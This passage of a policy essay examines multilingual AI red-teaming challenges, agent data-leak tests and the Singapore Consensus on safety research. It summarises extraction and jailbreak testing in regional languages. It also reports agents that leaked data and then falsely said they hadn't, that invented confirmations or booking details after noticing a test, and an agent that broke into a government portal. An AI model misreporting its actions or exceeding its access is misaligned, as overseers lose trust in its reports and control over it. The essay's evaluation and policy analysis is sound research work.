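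The figures of 67.2 and 49.2 percent aren't failure rates either, because they leave out every response that a participant read and did not flag. (IMDA at one point mistakenly calls such a figure a share of "all prompts".) The gap between them may also partly reflect differences in grading. Staff affiliated with IMDA graded the English responses, while each country appointed its own grader for the regional ones. Local graders may have been stricter, or better at spotting a local insult. Participants also wrote different prompts in the two halves, and some may have been more inventive in their own language.

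IMDA acknowledges several of these problems and treats its results as "indicative signals". It concludes that safeguards against cultural bias "may not hold up as well" outside English. Campaign Asia left out this caution and reported that bias was "significantly higher in regional languages", which may be true but can't be established from this challenge.

### Data leaks in 14 countries

IMDA's second challenge, in January 2026, tested for leaks of hidden data, a harm that is easier to grade. More than 80 experts from 14 countries tried to extract this data from simulated AI applications (IMDA, *Challenge Report*, 2026). Each application held a secret string of text, and an attempt succeeded if the participant obtained it, so nobody had to judge whether a reply was offensive. Participants faced seven tasks in English and the same seven in a regional language.

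Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines joined the original nine countries, which added the Khmer, Lao and Burmese languages. Observers came from the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance and the international network of safety institutes.

IMDA calculated success rates from the number of attempts this time. It sorted the attempts into four groups by the kind of weakness they tested.

| Weakness tested | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
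|---|---|---|
| Recognising the purpose of a request across languages | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Handling unusual forms of text | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Resisting social and cultural pressure | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Keeping to the operator's instructions | 46.28% | 47.25% |

The applications did clearly worse in regional languages on two of the four. The difference on operators' instructions is about one percentage point, too small to mean much. On social and cultural pressure, the applications leaked less often in regional languages than in English, although IMDA's commentary describes them as "susceptible". The applications aren't safe in English either, because they gave up their secrets in almost half of attempts.

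These figures are better than those from 2024, but they still have a weakness because the regional column averages the countries' rates without weighting them by number of attempts. If participants in one country succeed in 9 of 10 attempts and those in another in 18 of 90, the average of the two rates is 55 percent, although only 27 percent of all attempts succeeded. IMDA does not publish the number of attempts by country, so readers can't check how much this matters. Averaging probably doesn't explain the gap of 31 points on unusual text, but it might explain the gap of 11 points on recognising a request's purpose.

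Success rates per attempt also depend on when people stop. Someone who succeeds at once and moves on has a 100% success rate, while someone who persists through 50 failures lowers the average. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early account of the event, describes an extreme case in which one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get data from an application in English, but succeeded immediately in Khmer. This is one person's experience rather than a rate, but it would still worry the Cambodian health ministry, whose chatbot holds women's questions about their pregnancies.

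The applications ran on only two models, Google's Gemma and a version of SEA-LION built on Gemma, so the results may not apply to other families of models. Results in one regional language also don't reliably carry over to others. Vietnamese participants found an approach that worked well in their own language, but it worked less well in others they tried, including Malay. A ministry in Laos would learn little about a model's performance in Lao from a good score in Thai or Malay.

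### Ten languages and two models

The safety institutes' multilingual test avoids the problem of unequal attempts by giving every model a fixed list of prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on this exercise, which Singapore led and Kenya took part in. The institutes translated English prompts into nine languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). Human graders then judged a reply acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

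The two models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2. On average, 85.1 percent of replies were acceptable for one and 73.7 percent for the other. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result, a modest gap and far smaller than the press figures from 2024 might suggest.

The averages hide weak results in some categories. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili only about half of the replies in that category were acceptable for at least one of the models. On privacy, English did worse than the best-scoring language, with an acceptability rate about 8 percent lower for one model and about 14 percent lower for the other.

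Small differences in the results mean little. Three of the five categories had only 100 prompts each, so if about 80 percent of replies are acceptable, chance alone could move that figure by roughly eight percentage points either way. The published results also come from one run per language, and most languages had few graders.

For a Kenyan ministry, the choice of model may matter more than the gap between Kiswahili and English. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category. But Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which, so the ministry can't use the results to choose between them. Anonymity may make companies and institutes more willing to take part, but it makes the test much less useful to buyers. The companies that promised in New Delhi to do more multilingual testing could fix this by publishing results for each named model.

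The exercise also checked whether an AI system can grade the replies. The AI judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9 percent of Japanese replies, 15.0 percent of Telugu ones and 10.6 percent of Mandarin ones. The most common reason was that the judge accepted harmful information because the reply opened with a warning. Relying on this judge alone would therefore make models look safer than they are.

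The AI judge disagreed with humans on no more than 5 percent of replies in Kiswahili and Malay, but it did worst in Japanese, a language with a great deal of digital text. An African institute that wants to save money on marking therefore has to check a sample of the judge's marks in both Kiswahili and French, because it can't predict the judge's accuracy from the amount of text available in each language.

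### Translated tests and local ones

Translation lets researchers compare languages, but a translated prompt may not suit the people who speak the language. Some prompts in the joint test mentioned Japanese media figures, whom a Telugu speaker is unlikely to know. Canada's team wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the replies by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. By those standards, some requests that were meant to be malicious no longer were. A French test graded in Paris might be similarly misleading in Dakar.

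SGToxicGuard, a dataset that *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) introduces, starts closer to home. It covers Singlish (Singapore's informal English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and it extends an earlier collection with more than 1,000 examples of hate speech in each language. Models have to do three tasks:

- reply to a toxic message without joining in;
- complete hateful statements, which shows which groups the model is biased against;
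- write posts for social media, which shows whether people could use it to spread hatred widely.

The last task is closest to the concerns of governments in the region, where Chua and colleagues list tension between communities as a societal risk. It also tests Singlish, which many Singaporeans would use with a chatbot but which a benchmark organised by official languages would leave out.

More local tests are coming. IMDA refers developers to SEA-SafeguardBench, a 2025 benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, and to SEA-Guard, a 2026 project to build a safeguard for them. But scores from local tests are hard to compare across languages. If a model does worse on a Tamil test than on a Malay one, the Tamil questions may simply be harder. A good test suite would include both a translated core for comparison and a local part that native speakers write from scratch.

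### Agents that handle other people's data

The institutes' next joint test dealt with AI agents because they can take actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, while a chatbot can only give a bad answer. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity.

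Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the rest came from public benchmarks. Kenya's tasks show how a member from the Global South can contribute to a test's content as well as its translation.

An agent fails if it carries out any part of a harmful task or refuses a harmless one. Without the second rule, a useless agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. Seah and colleagues aimed more to improve methods for testing agents than to measure particular models.

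The exercise suggested that agents struggle with sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. Singapore and South Korea followed this up in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 12 everyday tasks, such as welcoming a new employee, booking a flight or processing a refund. Each country's institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each of three agents, for a total of 720 runs. The table gives the percentage of runs in which an agent did everything correctly and handled all the data safely.

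| Agent | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

These rates look much worse than another set of figures from the same runs, in which the agents met between 74 and 94 percent of the criteria for correctness and between 80 and 100 percent of those for safety. Both sets are accurate, but they differ because each task had several criteria and a run failed if the agent missed any one of them. An agent that meets each of 12 criteria 90 percent of the time, independently, will meet all of them in only 28 percent of runs (0.9 to the power of 12). The rate for complete runs is the relevant one for a patient whose records leak.

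Agents that completed a task correctly could still mishandle data. In one task, an agent had to update a customer on a late laptop without revealing the company's suppliers or costs. In Singapore's runs, two of the agents met every correctness criterion each time, but both had at least one safety lapse in every run.

Agent B's results on Singapore's tasks are a warning about precision. It had a clean run 58.3 percent of the time in one environment and 35.0 percent in the other, with the same tasks and the same model. A buyer who saw only one of those figures would be much too confident in it. (The institutes' first results, in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), come from 11 scenarios and a different set of models, so they can't serve as a third measurement.)

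Baek and colleagues did not compare languages, so their results can't show whether an agent that protects a customer's records in English would also do so in Malay or Khmer.

### How close the tests come to loss of control

Most of these tests measure stereotypes, toxic language, whether systems help with crime, and leaks of private information. Ministries in the region already worry about these societal risks, which are also technical failures of the kind that safety researchers study. For example, it is an alignment failure if an operator tells a system to keep a record private and the system reveals it in Khmer.

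The agent tests come closest to testing for loss of control. Baek and colleagues looked for five kinds of failure, one of which is an agent using systems or records outside its task. OpenAI's agent did this on a much larger scale when it broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. In one run, an agent noted that it must not tell a customer about the company's internal risk rating, revealed the customer's rating, and then reported that it hadn't. In another, an agent reported a payment confirmation it had never seen and added the flights to a calendar. In a few runs of the flight task, agents remarked that the website seemed to be a test, and one of them then made up the booking details instead of trying again. People who supervise AI systems depend on accurate reports and on systems behaving the same way in tests as in use. But ordinary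 errors explain these cases as well as a hidden goal would, and Baek and colleagues found that remarks about being in a test were rare.

The multilingual results do not measure catastrophic risk. A model that reveals a password in Lao might also explain how to make a pathogen in Lao, since the same weakness in safety training could cause both. But it might just as well refuse, because developers guard that subject more heavily, or give a useless answer, because it performs poorly on biology in Lao. Finding out would require a direct test, which none of these exercises included.

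The tests also cover some regions better than others. Kiswahili is the only African language in the tests that governments ran, and none of those tests covered Spanish, Portuguese, Quechua or Guaraní. The joint test of ten languages is also ageing, because it used models from 2024 and developers have since released several newer generations.

An inexpensive next step would be to run the 12 Korean and Singaporean tasks in English, Khmer and Kiswahili with the same three agents. Running each task ten times per language and agent would make a total of 1,080 runs, and native speakers could check a tenth of them by hand, as the two institutes did. Every language would have the same number of attempts, so the result would be a true failure rate. The test would also show whether agents overstep their permissions more often when their instructions are not in English.

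## Whether regional dialogue changes safety research

Running such a test in English, Khmer and Kiswahili requires a funder to pay for it and a research team to put it ahead of other work. Lists of research priorities can influence both decisions. The most prominent list from Southeast Asia is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, first published in May 2025 and revised in July 2026. Singapore's government organised the meetings behind it, so the Consensus is a good place to look for evidence of whether regional dialogue has changed what safety researchers work on.

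### Three signs of influence

The easiest sign to check is who takes part, using a list of names with each person's role and institution. Roles matter because the people who write a draft decide what everyone else comments on. Institutions are an imperfect guide to where people come from, since a Kenyan researcher at Oxford is counted under Britain, but they show which organisations have a say.

A second sign of influence is which problems the list includes. A match between the list and a region's concerns is weak evidence, because people everywhere share many of those concerns. The evidence is much stronger if people in the region asked to add a problem before it appeared, the previous edition omitted it, and a draft, comment or citation links their request to the new text.

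What people fund or build after a regional dialogue matters most, because adding a research request to a list takes little effort. Good evidence would be a grant, fellowship, dataset or laboratory test that cites the request or probably wouldn't exist without it.

Suppose Cambodia's health ministry finds in January that its pregnancy chatbot leaks records in Khmer. A Cambodian researcher raises this at a conference in May, and in July the conference report lists leaks in low-resource languages as a priority for the first time. In the autumn, a foundation quotes that line in a call for proposals. Any one of these steps could be a coincidence, but all of them together would be hard to explain without Cambodia's influence.

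### Why Americans and Chinese meet in Singapore

Harjani (2025) describes managing relations with both China and the United States as perhaps the most daunting challenge for Singapore's AI policy, because both countries believe dominance in AI will decide global leadership. Singapore's position between them also makes it useful as a host. It has working relations with both and is not competing with either to build the most powerful models. "We do not have such deep pockets," its digital minister said when she opened the 2026 meeting (Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). But Singapore has enough expertise to be taken seriously. By one measure Harjani cites, AI patents granted per person, it ranked seventh in the world in 2023.

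The timing also helped, because the United States and Britain had not signed the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who worked on the Consensus, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit had wrongly suggested "that people don't agree about AI safety", and that Singapore was clever to show otherwise. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

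*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) highlights "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that rivals can share without giving up much competitive advantage. It compares this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information. Its examples of such research include thresholds for unacceptable risk and shared records of serious incidents.

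This approach makes it easier for rivals to endorse the same document, but it also affects what they discuss. Incident records would help both countries that import AI and those that build it. Better safeguards in the Lao language would be just as harmless to share, but neither American nor Chinese developers have much reason to bring them up.

### Who wrote the two editions

In 2025 an eight-member planning committee prepared a draft of the first edition, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from organisations such as Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and NIST. All participants received the draft, and several rounds of written and in-person comments followed. The second edition, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), updated the first in much the same way around a May 2026 meeting with participants from 13 countries.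 Its three lead writers work at Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI in Beijing.

Neither edition records who proposed which item. The procedure also favours problems already in the source documents, because a participant has to raise any other problem and others have to agree.

The 2026 steering committee has 14 members. Five work at institutions in China, three in Singapore, four in the United States and two in Canada. None works at an institution in Africa, Latin America, India or the rest of Southeast Asia. If China and Singapore count as part of the Global South, it holds eight of the 14 seats, but that majority would mean little to a ministry in Jakarta or Nairobi.

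The longer lists of individual contributors look like this, sorted by place of institution:

| Place of institution | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | about 20 | about 22 |
| China | 13 | 14 |
| India | 0 | 2 |
| Rest of Southeast Asia | 0 | 1 |
| Latin America | 1 | 0 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 |
| All contributors, worldwide | 106 | 94 |

The small numbers could be off by one or two, because some affiliations in 2026 are missing or hard to place. The Latin American contributor in 2025 worked for the French institute Inria and its Chilean branch. The Southeast Asian contributor in 2026 came from AI Safety Asia, which works across Asia.

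Only two of the 94 contributors were from India: an official at the technology ministry and Urvashi Aneja, who had introduced the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in Delhi. Singapore used the Delhi summit to publicise its plans for the second meeting, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), so contacts made there may have helped to involve them.

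The arrival of Chinese companies was a bigger change. In 2025 China's contributors came from universities, research institutes and Concordia AI. In 2026 Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei also sent people. Singapore has therefore done more to broaden dialogue among countries that build advanced AI than to include its neighbours.

ASEAN's digital ministers met American officials, Amazon and Google in Singapore that same week, according to AAP's *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment*. But the list of contributors to the Consensus includes no officials from ASEAN governments other than Singapore's.

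Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues acknowledge that contributors from "some, but not all, parts of the world" drafted the text in English, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI.

### What the second edition added

Both editions cover three kinds of research. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification. Control means monitoring a system after its release and stepping in when it misbehaves. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience, or preparing society for the failures and misuse that still occur.

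Both leave out policy research. That excludes much of what governments in these regions want help with, such as procurement rules and access to computing power, before anyone has discussed whether it matters.

The 2026 edition of the Consensus covers languages slightly more than the 2025 edition, which mentioned them only as an obstacle to cleaning training data, because text from the internet comes in so many of them. The 2026 edition repeats this point and adds safety tests "across many languages" to a list of four persistent problems with benchmarks. The addition cites a 2024 paper rather than results from the data-leak challenge that IMDA ran in January 2026, even though two IMDA staff helped coordinate the writing of the Consensus. Languages are also missing from the edition's priorities for officials, which are sorted into seven policy areas, so a minister who reads only that part won't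 see them.

On culture, the first edition observed that people disagree about how AI should behave and suggested learning from institutions such as voting. The second edition repeats this and warns against "pluralism washing", in which technical ways of balancing opinions distract from bias and unequal power. Okolo and other regional critics would probably agree. However, most of the papers the second edition cites for the warning date from 2020 to 2022, before any of the summits, so the warning more likely came from academic criticism than from regional dialogue. Neither edition recommends research on particular local harms, such as the caste and ethnic stereotypes that participants found in Singapore's first red-teaming challenge.

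Scams are the most surprising case. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* lists AI-enabled scams among the reasons for updating the Consensus, and Teo discussed them under the first of four concerns in her opening speech. The 2025 edition did not name them as a research problem, and the 2026 edition gives them half a sentence about teaching the public to avoid manipulation, alongside a remark that fraudsters can hijack AI agents. It does not call for research measuring how much AI increases a scam centre's takings, the kind of estimate Ee and Kraprayoon wanted. Either Singapore didn't press the point or other participants weren't persuaded.

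Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, went from a few paragraphs in 2025 to having their own section and policy area. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues explain that these models are now only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and that users can remove their safeguards. One promising method is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. In one experiment, a model trained on data filtered to remove text on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to relearning that material as models with safeguards added later.

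This matters to any country that adapts an open model for its own languages, as Singapore did with SEA-LION, because the adapted model inherits the effects of the original developer's filtering, including its gaps. A filter that works well only in English could miss the same material in Vietnamese. The 2026 edition says that filters must work in many languages, but it gives the models' growing capability as the reason for the new section and does not mention demand from countries that use them.

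Loss of control was prominent in both editions. The second makes it more concrete, with tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves to other computers or resist shutdown. It also describes agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs, and discusses whether people could lose control gradually as AI takes over economic and political roles. According to both editions, current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control, though the second was written before OpenAI told Australia about the break-in at its Medicare portal. Unlike the Delhi declaration, dialogue in Singapore clearly did not push frontier risk off the agenda.

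### Where the resilience section came from

The first edition, in 2025, had one paragraph on societal resilience, at the end of the part on control. The 2026 edition has a whole part on it, covering how to monitor AI's spread and use, how to respond to incidents, and what rules and infrastructure AI agents need. Some of this is reorganisation, since the first edition already covered tracing the origin of models and checking the identity of agents in the part on control. The additions include public education about AI.

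In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, delivered in Delhi in February 2026, Teo (2026) said that almost every policymaker she met was "very, very upset" about harmful AI-generated images. She advised starting with "near and present dangers" because her ASEAN colleagues might lose interest in anything more theoretical. Five months later, the Consensus gave the sexual abuse of children and other image-based abuse a separate policy area, whereas the first edition had mentioned deepfakes only in passing. This timing suggests that Southeast Asia influenced the change, but does not establish it.

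The timing is consistent with regional dialogue having influenced the change, but Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say they made resilience a separate part because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They cite a UNICEF finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported having their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year, which would alarm ministers in any region.

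The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 is another likely source of the new part of the Consensus, which the Consensus links to the report's chapter on building societal resilience. Crediting the change to regional demand would require a draft or comment showing that someone from the region asked for it.

### Hosting a discussion and shaping it

Singapore helps produce the document as well as hosting the discussions. In 2026 IMDA supplied one member of the steering committee, two of the seven writing coordinators and four of the seven people in the secretariat.

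The text also shows traces of Singapore's interests. The 2026 edition adds a paragraph saying that independent testing firms can support certification and help buyers decide what to procure. On the first day of the conference, Teo announced a scheme to accredit such firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* calls it the first of its kind in Asia.

The second sign of influence is a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. It sets out ten principles, including "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The subject suits Singapore, which wants to specialise in using AI safely instead of building the largest models. In February Teo had predicted that systems of several agents would "come up quite prominently" at the meeting. But companies selling agents also wanted guidance, and Bengio, Kankanhalli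 and colleagues describe the subject as a pressing need from industry, so Singapore may have had the most influence where companies already agreed with it.

Even if Singapore has real influence on safety research, the rest of Southeast Asia may not. Teo calls safety part of her country's "value proposition", a way to attract companies and researchers. Laos has no testing industry like Singapore's to promote. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written for the OECD, IMDA officials say that research should take account of regional needs, but they describe Southeast Asia's other governance concerns as coming "besides" the priorities in the Consensus. Their main example of representing the region is the red-teaming challenge, which took place before the first edition.

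Singapore could improve matters with little effort. It chairs the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, so it could ask the group to nominate two researchers from other member states for the next steering committee. It could also publish the comments on each draft so that outsiders could see whose requests succeeded.

### The International AI Safety Report

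Twenty-nine countries nominated members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel in 2026. Nine of them, not counting Singapore, are in Africa (three), Latin America (three), South Asia (India) and Southeast Asia (Indonesia and the Philippines). The report's reviewers also included two technology companies, Rwanda's Digital Umuganda and Kenya's Qhala, and India's Digital Futures Lab.

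The writers were a far less international group. Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers besides the chair, and none lists an affiliation in Africa, Latin America, India or Southeast Asia. Two of the 24 senior advisers work at Latin American universities.

Nine countries from these regions had nominees on the panel, but the team still dropped bias, privacy and environmental harm from the 2026 edition "following extensive consultation". This suggests that a nominee's influence can be limited, although the nominees may have agreed to the change.

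None of the chapter headings mentions languages or access. Languages do come up, since Lee Tiedrich, a senior adviser, said in Delhi that Yoshua Bengio had highlighted the need to adapt evaluations to different cultures and norms (Teo). Access appears mainly in figures on who uses AI. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses it in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Indian minister calls for fair access in his foreword, so this is his government's position, not a finding of the writing team.

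Because the report makes no policy recommendations, it is most likely to influence research funding through the Singapore Consensus, which turns its findings into an agenda. A Kenyan or Brazilian nominee who gets a problem into the report could therefore influence the Consensus indirectly, without attending the conference.

### Money, fellowships and laboratory work

There is much less evidence of funding. In May 2026 Teo welcomed "offers of funding" for research projects prioritised through the Consensus, but she didn't name a funder, a sum or a project. She also said Singapore funds research on responsible AI under its national research plan. That is a government funding its own priorities, so it doesn't show that regional dialogue changed anyone else's.

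The region has built more safety research than outside funders have paid for. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* presents the second red-teaming challenge and the joint agent tests with South Korea alongside the Consensus. Both gave researchers methods they can reuse. But the red-teaming series began in November 2024, five months before the first conference, so the Consensus can't have caused it. The tests show that a government in the region can produce safety research, but not whether researchers in London or San Francisco have changed their work because of it.

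Fellowships have the same limitation. Abungu's ILINA Program and the Cape Town hub give African researchers a better chance of influencing the field later, but for now a programme in Nairobi can grow without changing what a laboratory in California studies.

Google worked with three Singapore agencies on a paper about how governments can use AI agents safely, according to AAP. The collaboration shows that a leading developer will work with a government that has specialists available. Few other governments in the region could provide staff from three agencies. The paper is also guidance on using agents, so it is weak evidence of a change in safety research.

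The most promising case began in Delhi, where companies pledged more multilingual testing after years of advocacy. The Frontier Model Forum later cited the pledge in its advice on dangerous capabilities. This is the closest thing to a documented link between a regional request and the work of frontier laboratories. The Forum's Chris Meserole also sits on the steering committee of the Consensus.

The evidence that regional dialogue changes safety research is still incomplete, because the advice doesn't show that any company has followed it. A member company could provide the missing evidence by publishing one named model's scores on a biological-risk test in English and in either Kiswahili or Khmer, and citing the Delhi commitment as its reason for doing so.
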